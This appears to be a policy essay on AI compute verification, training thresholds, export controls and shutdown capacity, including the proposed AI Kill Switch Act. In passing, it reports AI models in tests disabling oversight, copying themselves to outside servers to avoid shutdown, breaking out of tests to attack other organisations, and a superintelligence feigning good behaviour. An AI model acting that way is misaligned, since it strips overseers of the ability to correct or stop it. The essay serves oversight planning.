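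1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching the operator, even if there are millions of records, so verification could take little work. But this calculation covers only work that passes through the tap.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses that weakness with a method for showing that a cluster ran no undeclared work. The method does not determine which work should be allowed or whether the declared work complies. The system overview argues that checking only the number of operations that went into a model, or the share of a cluster's time spent on training, would probably not be enough against a determined cheater.

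Engineers still have basic problems to solve. An operator could keep an undeclared model in a server's spare memory, so a verifier may want proof that the operator has wiped that memory. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying AI compute. One obstacle is the price of test hardware. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. The Institute for Progress therefore wants a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to lend researchers hardware they could tamper with and break.

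It also proposes two kinds of prize. Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as using power readings to work out what a cluster is doing. In a larger contest, teams would each get a small cluster and a budget, make mock agreements with one another, and win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The last step would be a fully verifiable pilot data centre, with intelligence agencies trying to get around its checks. The precedent is Project Vela, the American research programme for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

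*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents these proposals as measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. A measure could meet that standard and still be useless if the danger proved irreversible, because the standard addresses only uncertainty about whether the danger will arrive.

Verification also keeps much of its value whether or not failures are recoverable. Companies that expect to learn from their mistakes could use it to agree on precautions that are too burdensome for any one of them to take alone, such as leaving dangerous virology data out of training, and to confirm that their competitors were complying. On the view that there is only one critical try, verification matters because rivals are unlikely to trust each other enough to stop before that try. People also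 have to develop verification early. The Institute for Progress expects that without it, governments wanting a reliable deal would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

### Restricting chips and training

Export controls are the main restriction in force. The United States limits sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. According to the Institute for Progress, the machine controls have given the US and its allies 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. But the US has only about 10 times as much computing power available as China, because China also gets chips and computing time from abroad. The US has approved some chip sales, including Nvidia's H200, and smugglers bring in other chips. Foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese front companies in third countries. Chinese developers can also legally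 rent the most powerful American chips abroad. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Location checks would expose smuggled chips but wouldn't show who is renting chips legally, so closing the rental gap requires records of the renters.

Export powers can also reach finished models, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when the US government used them to make it withdraw two.

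A limit on training, by contrast, applies to a government's own companies as well as to its rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the strictest kind, a treaty that would cap the number of operations in a training run and track chips to enforce the cap until superintelligence could be developed safely. According to the proposal, the US would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but a race to build superintelligence would be more dangerous.

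Someone who shares that judgement will value restriction far above tracking or verification, since only restriction can prevent an attempt whose failure would be unrecoverable. Someone who thinks failures are recoverable would expect the same treaty to delay useful products and the failures people expect to learn from. The value of export controls depends less on which view is right. Even if every failure is recoverable, they may give defenders a few extra months to patch software before foreign attackers have equally strong models.

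### How training thresholds age

Lawmakers often identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have spared small companies as computing got cheaper. But because a model had to meet both conditions, falling prices could only have reduced the bill's coverage. If a training run cost $120 million one year and the same run cost $60 million two years later, the second model would have been exempt despite being no safer than the first.

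Some leading models already fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed the recent growth in capabilities more to better algorithms than to bigger training runs.

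If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that *g* was about 6. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The Institute for Progress thinks the gain may be at least tenfold a year, which would bring the figure down to 10²⁴.

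The same arithmetic affects how many chips a treaty can safely leave unmonitored. Supporters of a halt have suggested that no unmonitored facility should hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long 16 of these chips, or a secret cluster of 1,000, would take to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes that training efficiency improves sixfold each year and that each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

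| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 400 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 66 years | 13 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 years | 9 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 22 months | 11 days |

A secret project would be harder than these figures suggest. Its staff would need to know the new methods and might have to run many experiments to find them, and a small cluster may not have enough memory for a large model. Even so, a computing limit that seems far too strict today could be too loose within three years.

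Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had since June recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would help only temporarily. With sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress (log 10/log 6 years). As chips get cheaper, more and more harmless projects will also cross the lower threshold.

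### What to limit instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It falls with better algorithms as well as more computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought this made it a much better measure than compute alone.

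Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining losses and explaining that they would make a poor limit because they don't reflect later reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, in which a higher index score means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
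|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It could also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. All of these require the developer's cooperation, but a government can count chips without it.

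Regulators could keep that advantage by limiting a company's total research compute instead of the size of each training run. Total spending on compute is very large even where individual runs are modest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leading developers now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers, according to the Institute for Progress.

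How much such a limit would slow research depends on how far clever researchers can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. On this model, a company that cut research from 50% of its computing power to 20% would progress about a third more slowly, if nothing else changed. Doubling research labour with the compute held fixed would speed progress up by 46%, which would nearly cancel the cut. Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and not the roughly 80% that METR estimated, because a company whose researchers get more productive has good reason to buy more chips for them. If he is right, limits on research compute would be more effective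 than METR's figure suggests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a rule that would reserve 80% of compute for customers. Enforcing it would require verification that can tell research from running models for customers. Much of modern training consists of a model generating answers and learning from the best ones, so its power use may look a lot like that of serving customers.

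### A verified agreement between the US and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the most detailed use of verification so far, in a scenario called Plan A that is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and monitor the large data centres to make sure nobody is secretly racing ahead. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, says about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres big enough to declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

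One danger of a long delay is that the world would keep building chips. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. This could be made possible with a remote kill switch, for instance, or by having the data centres built in a third country, where an attack need not start a war. The plan is meant to return both sides roughly to where they began and so make the agreement's failure recoverable, although it does nothing about algorithms discovered in the meantime.

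Much of the equipment does not exist yet. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists remaining tasks, including finding ways to refit data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that better equipment would be enough, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring devices and whoever settles disputes. Monitoring can also reveal a breach without giving either government a reason to keep to the deal once the balance of power has shifted. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for explaining at length how governments would see all computing without providing a procedure for deciding what to do next. States have kept to arms-control treaties without full trust, which weakens Friedman's objection about trust. The missing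 procedure is a more serious problem, because a government that detects a breach and then argues about it for months has gained little from detecting it.

Anthropic's disclosure raised another problem. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user pointed out that publishing algorithms is safe under Plan A only because every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If leading models need less computing than people thought, smaller clusters have to be monitored too. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so the pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had referred to "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that matching one of them with the latest methods would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

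In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and that only restrictions on sharing research could prevent this. Another commenter thought such an algorithm was unlikely and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A third preferred to let algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of chips, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

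Kokotajlo gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. At those odds, a verification research programme that is useless without such an agreement breaks even only if it increases the agreement's value by at least 5 to 20 times the programme's cost. Someone with the one-try view would think that a very low threshold, but someone with the many-try view might not, and would have to justify the programme by its more modest uses, such as agreements between companies.

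### The chokepoint objection

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that trying to keep powerful AI from most people is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, but they work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. If one technical advance made training much cheaper, the controls would fail, and the damage would be worse if governments had relied on them instead of preparing society to cope.

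Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to grow. A government that wanted to keep its few months' advantage would next have to control downloadable models, then online access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They cite the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually rolled those restrictions back. They do not reject every control, and call chip export controls a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

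Estimates of China's lag broadly support their figure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. That leaves a gap of six or seven months, close to the average Epoch AI has observed. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so even a large improvement in export controls would add only months.

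The objection is strongest against controls on misuse, the essay's subject, where the concern is how soon criminals get a dangerous ability after the leading companies do. A critical try is more likely to happen at a leading company, and the time its followers take to catch up is weak evidence of how long an agreement could hold the leaders back. Slowing the leaders may also slow the followers, who would have fewer advanced models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

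Proponents of the one-try view can also reply that compute is still a bottleneck at the frontier. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year despite the company's efficient training, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a few years, a thousand hidden chips might be enough to reproduce today's best model, but the first system able to overpower humanity will probably come from a much larger cluster. That makes limits on the largest clusters more durable than attempts to keep a known ability from spreading, though a large enough algorithmic advance could make both ineffective.

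The value of a few months' delay depends on how much people can reduce the risk in that time. Suppose the risk at a critical try is 40% and each extra year of preparation halves it. A six-month delay then reduces the risk to about 28%, which would justify very large sacrifices. If halving the risk takes twenty years, the same delay reduces it only to about 39%. Christiano and Marks, who expect preparation to help a great deal, therefore have more reason to want a short delay than Yudkowsky does. Someone as pessimistic as he is needs a halt of decades, and efficiency gains would weaken any limit on compute the most over a period that long.

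## The capacity to shut down or roll back an AI system

Limits on computing power can delay a dangerous system, but somebody still has to be able to stop one that is already running. A leading model is harder to stop than most software because many copies of it run at once, often in data centres that belong to other companies, and its agents may hold passwords to systems that the developer doesn't control.

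### From one blocked account to a full halt

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, lists measures ranging from suspending a single account to shutting down a whole system. It does not explain how an operator would carry them out, but each requires the operator to build something in advance.

| Measure | What the operator does | What the operator needs beforehand |
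|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Cuts off one customer, or everyone whose use fits a suspicious pattern | Reliable identity checks, and logs that link each action to an account |
| Slow the system | Caps the model's speed or the number of chips it can use | Central control over how work reaches the chips |
| Disable an ability | Withdraws web access, for example, or permission to run code | Permissions stored outside the model, which staff can revoke one at a time |
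| Roll back | Sends requests to an earlier version or a backup system | A stored copy of the earlier model and its software, chips to run it on, and tests showing that customers' systems still work with it |
| Suspend | Stops all requests but keeps the model ready to restart | A complete list of the places where the model is running |
| Shut down | Ends every copy, including those in internal use or still in training | The same list, agreements with cloud companies, and a way to cancel the passwords that agents hold |

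Rollback replaces a model but does not undo what it did. Any payments an agent made, changes to another company's files, or programs left running on a rented server will remain. Rollback also removes a fault only if the earlier version predates it, so going back one version does not help if the fault came from training data that both versions share. An operator therefore has good reason to keep several old versions and to store them where the current model cannot alter them.

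After a full halt, investigators need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that the model requires to run) and the company's records of how the system operated. Under the bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve both. But somebody could steal or restart a preserved model.

If the operator can't or won't stop the system, the obvious fallback is to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials could identify. Finding the hardware might be difficult, and if the company refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even if officials cut the power,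 the system might keep running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection continued operating on backup power.

### Copies and services that a shutdown order cannot reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's government, which wants the power to order shutdowns, concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

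Theft has the same result. Winter and Bullock point out that a laboratory with secure weights can respond to an alarming test result by delaying release, but a foreign power that already has the weights can still use them however it likes. Shutting down the original could then make matters worse, because the thief would have a working model and the defenders would not. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A model that copied itself to outside servers would pose the same problem. Money spent on protecting weights therefore partly serves to preserve the ability to shut a model down.

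Even when a shutdown switch works, officials may not dare to use it on a system that provides a vital service. Suppose a halt would cause a loss of *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if the danger were real. An official who wants to minimise expected losses should order the halt when the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. If hospitals and power companies depend on the system, *C* might be 8 and *L* 10, which puts the threshold at 80%. If a tested backup can take over most of the work and cuts *C* to 2, the threshold falls to 20%. A backup therefore makes a timely shutdown more likely, even if the organisation that paid for it never thought about AI escaping control.

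### Warning, decision and mechanism

Shutdown capacity has value only as an option, and exercising the option takes three things. A warning must arrive in time, somebody with authority must decide to act, and the mechanism must work. If *w*, *d* and *m* are the probabilities of these, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, and *L* is the loss that a shutdown would avert, the capacity is worth

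*w* × *d* × *m* × *L*.

The table applies this to illustrative figures.

| Case | Warning in time | Decision | Mechanism works | Chance of success | Loss at stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-try | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Many-try | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 20 | about 15 |
| One-try, with almost no warning | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 3 |

Shutdown capacity is worth the same under the one-try and many-try views when the chance of a warning is about 5%. At 50%, it is worth about ten times as much under the one-try view, although it is far less likely to work. At 1%, it is worth only a fifth as much under the one-try view.

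People who accept every other number in the table can still disagree about the chance of a warning. Christiano and Marks expect AI systems to try deceiving people before they are good at it, so a warning would be fairly likely. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to behave well until it can win, so the first clear sign might come too late. A funder who gives the one-try view a 30% probability would value the capacity at about 56 if they were optimistic like Christiano and Marks (0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 15.4), and at about 12 if they were pessimistic like Yudkowsky. To pass the no-regret test, the capacity would have to cost less than 15 in the optimistic case and less than 3 in the pessimistic one.

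The chance of a warning also affects what else a funder should buy. If a warning is 50% likely, raising the chance of a decision from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 30 to the value under the one-try view. If a warning is only 1% likely, the same improvement adds 0.6, while raising the chance of a warning by ten percentage points adds 30. A funder who thinks warnings are that unlikely should pay for better detection, such as audits of a model's internals, before better switches.

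Multiplying the three probabilities can mislead if the estimate of the mechanism's reliability covers all dangerous systems, because the mechanism would be used only on those that gave a warning. These systems will tend to be less capable and easier to switch off. The mechanism's reliability may therefore be higher than 0.6 when there is a warning, but this doesn't help if there isn't one.

How quickly an AI system must be shut down depends on how fast it could put itself out of reach. OpenAI took about six days to detect the intrusion into Hugging Face. If a future system could establish copies elsewhere in two days, a six-day detection delay would make the shutdown too late, however fast the later steps were.

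### When the recovery machinery fails

Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander shows how a correction can destroy the means of making further corrections. NASA's engineers had built the lander to accept software updates by radio, and it had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. On 11 November 1982, they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a repair. Engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but failed.

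The radio link made some of the lander's faults correctable, but only while the link itself worked. Yudkowsky argues that it never made the lander as accessible as a car in a garage. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by running its shutdown controls on the network that the model's agents use, or by letting those agents maintain the controls.

Unlike a battery update, an AI system might also deliberately interfere with a shutdown or rollback. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Such tests can be misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown, for example, turned out to come from unclear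 instructions. An operator should still assume that a model might interfere with any control it can reach.

Developers do have an advantage over NASA, because they can walk into the building. They can give a data centre several separate ways to stop a model, such as a software command, a switch that disconnects the network, and staff who can turn off the machines. If each works 60% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one of the three will work about 94% of the time:

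1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

The three switches may not be independent. Separate switches protect well against accidents such as a bad update, but less well against a system that has persuaded the staff nothing is wrong, since that would defeat all three at once.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to take leading models offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

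The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. American customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, even though the government had not forbidden them to use them.

All three steps worked in this case. Outside researchers supplied the warning, officials acted on it, and the company complied. This is decent evidence for the high probabilities in the many-try row. It is weak evidence about a critical try, because the danger was that people would misuse the models, and nothing was trying to prevent the withdrawal. The episode also shows that officials who want to stop a model will use whatever law they have. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

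### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The company would carry out the order. According to Anadolu Agency, officials could not shut down a system themselves and would have no direct access to a developer's servers.

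The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which should help keep the thresholds from going out of date.

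Four kinds of incident could lead to an order:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

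The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

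Fines could reach $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that only just qualified, the higher fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. But if a system earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, its owner might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The Attorney General could also sue, which would give such a company another reason to comply.

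The bill probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, even though its sponsors cite that incident. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Officials could perhaps extend coverage to unreleased models through the annual update. But the bill does not let them change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to remove the testing exception.

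This gap matters most to people who hold the one-try view, because the most dangerous system may be one that no customer has used. They should also worry that the Secretary can issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". A company would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a reasonable time for gathering facts under the many-try view but could use up all the time available at a critical try.

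Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the law quickly enough to deal with problems such as hacking. Companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. The bill could also put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He considers the switch a danger to free speech because officials could abuse their power over a technology that people use to communicate. Similar worries helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010.

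The reporting deadline and the exception for testing justify Thierer's doubt about speed. That doubt is a reason to rewrite those parts, but it does not count against requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems. The point about China is weaker if a critical try is most likely to happen at a leading American company. *Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

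In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the next Congress might support kill switches, but he is less sure of this than he is that they would support measures to stop the theft of weights. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House, where Democrats will have at least 250 seats, and 67 in the Senate, where they will have at least 56.

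### California's proposals and the case for drills

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to have a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he asked state agencies how to require one, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. He announced their recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

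Under a California proposal, the state could act before an AI system caused harm. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe was imminent.

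These terms are better than the federal bill's for someone worried about a critical try, because an official who can act on a threat may still act in time. They also require more judgement, since evidence of a threat will usually be less certain than evidence of an accident. The recommendations are not law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with them to enact the recommendations.

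The most useful recommendation may be to test shutdown procedures. Al Bayan reports that independent technical bodies would do this regularly, including checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. Companies would draw up the procedures with their cloud providers, and the procedures would have to cover stopping training and disabling agents. The federal bill would let officials investigate at any time whether a company had kept the ability to shut its systems down, but would not require a check until the company had carried out an emergency order.

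It is unclear whether any developer has rehearsed a full shutdown with its cloud providers and the government. Such drills appear mostly in proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by Mengesha, describes rollback and incident response as underdeveloped compared with prevention. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and add new scenarios after drills and real incidents. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in such preparation without outside pressure, because they would pay for it while everybody shared the benefit.

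Drills would also replace guesses about the mechanism with measurements, though it takes many drills to show that a procedure is reliable. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Developers could rehearse account blocks and rollbacks that often, but probably not full shutdowns. Drills on a cooperative model measure the reliability that matters under the many-try view. To learn how the mechanism works on a model that resists, testers would have to instruct a model to resist in an isolated environment, and even that would only show how well today's models can do it.

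### Whether governments should have wider emergency powers

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI, but they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list of preparations. They accept that the standard catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligence, require fast executive action "above all else". But they worry that a government could use the same powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents, especially as AI becomes more powerful.

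They point to a dispute in which the US Department of War threatened or took action against Anthropic over the company's position in a contract negotiation. They think the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. But the actions in question, cutting a company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model, might also be necessary in a real emergency. They prefer measures that help a government protect people without equally increasing its ability to threaten them, such as testing models and hiring experts. They also suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

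The best argument for including a shutdown power is that governments can act without one. In June, officials used an export law that wasn't designed for the purpose. A specific law could at least set out what evidence they need, how far they may go and who reviews the decision. Preparation also takes time, as Winter and Bullock themselves stress, and a legislature that waited for an emergency would have to write these limits in a hurry.

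The value of a shutdown law depends on its wording. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order whenever a covered system pursued an unintended goal outside testing. A hostile official could probably find an example of that in any widely used model. The official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. California's requirement that an order be withdrawn once the danger has passed is better, but it still relies on officials to acknowledge that the danger has passed. If orders expired after two weeks unless a court renewed them, the power would keep almost all of its value in an emergency and be much less useful for punishing a company.

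Suppose the expected harm from abuse of a shutdown power is 20, in the units used above. The power would then be worth having if the one-try view is correct and warnings are likely, since the benefit of 150 exceeds 20. It would not be worth having if the many-try view is correct, where the benefit is about 15, or if the one-try view is correct but warnings almost never come. A company's own ability to stop its models is much easier to justify, because it gives officials little new power and the company will need it for ordinary faults. Funders who disagree about AI risk could agree to pay for that ability, for backups and for drills, while continuing to argue about who should be able to order a shutdown.

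## Trained staff in governments and independent bodies

Anyone who can order a shutdown needs staff who can judge whether the evidence justifies one. Winter and Bullock consider recruiting and keeping such people the most important part of preparing a government to deal with AI. They propose that governments hire more experts than current rules require, so that enough are in place if a model suddenly turns out to threaten national security.

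### Why people may adapt better than tests and thresholds

The main argument for spending on people is that they can change tasks, while a threshold or a test suite stays as written. The $100 million cost condition in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have been out of date within months. Winter and Bullock point out that by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed to pass a new law to change the figure. If the law had left the definition to officials who understood its purpose, they could have noticed the problem within weeks and proposed a better measure.

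People who build tests can also move to other work. In its cost estimate for CAISI, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes hiring engineers early to write tests and later moving them to new priorities, such as running the tests. But it assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". AISI's simulated company networks lasted far less time than that once models began to beat them. If tests need replacing within months, most of the engineers will be too busy replacing them to help much in an emergency, however adaptable they are. This supports Winter and Bullock's call for more staff than the routine work requires.

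Staff expertise also goes out of date. Developers keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who moves from a company to a government gradually loses touch with how the company trains its models. Staff therefore need regular work on unreleased models to stay useful.

### Judging a safety argument and investigating an accident

Assessment and investigation, two of the jobs that governments want AI experts to do, differ more than they appear to. An assessor reads a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release and looks for a danger the developer overlooked. An investigator works backwards from something that has gone wrong to find its cause.

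| | Assessor, before release | Investigator, after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results, training records and the model itself | Logs, interviews and re-enactments |
| Source of time pressure | The launch date | Evidence may disappear, or the fault may recur |
| Typical mistake | Accepting a plausible assumption | Settling on the first explanation that fits |
| Value if the failure is irrecoverable | High, if the developer heeds the warning | Almost none, except from earlier near misses |

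The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, partly because its investigators may have to criticise other parts of the government.

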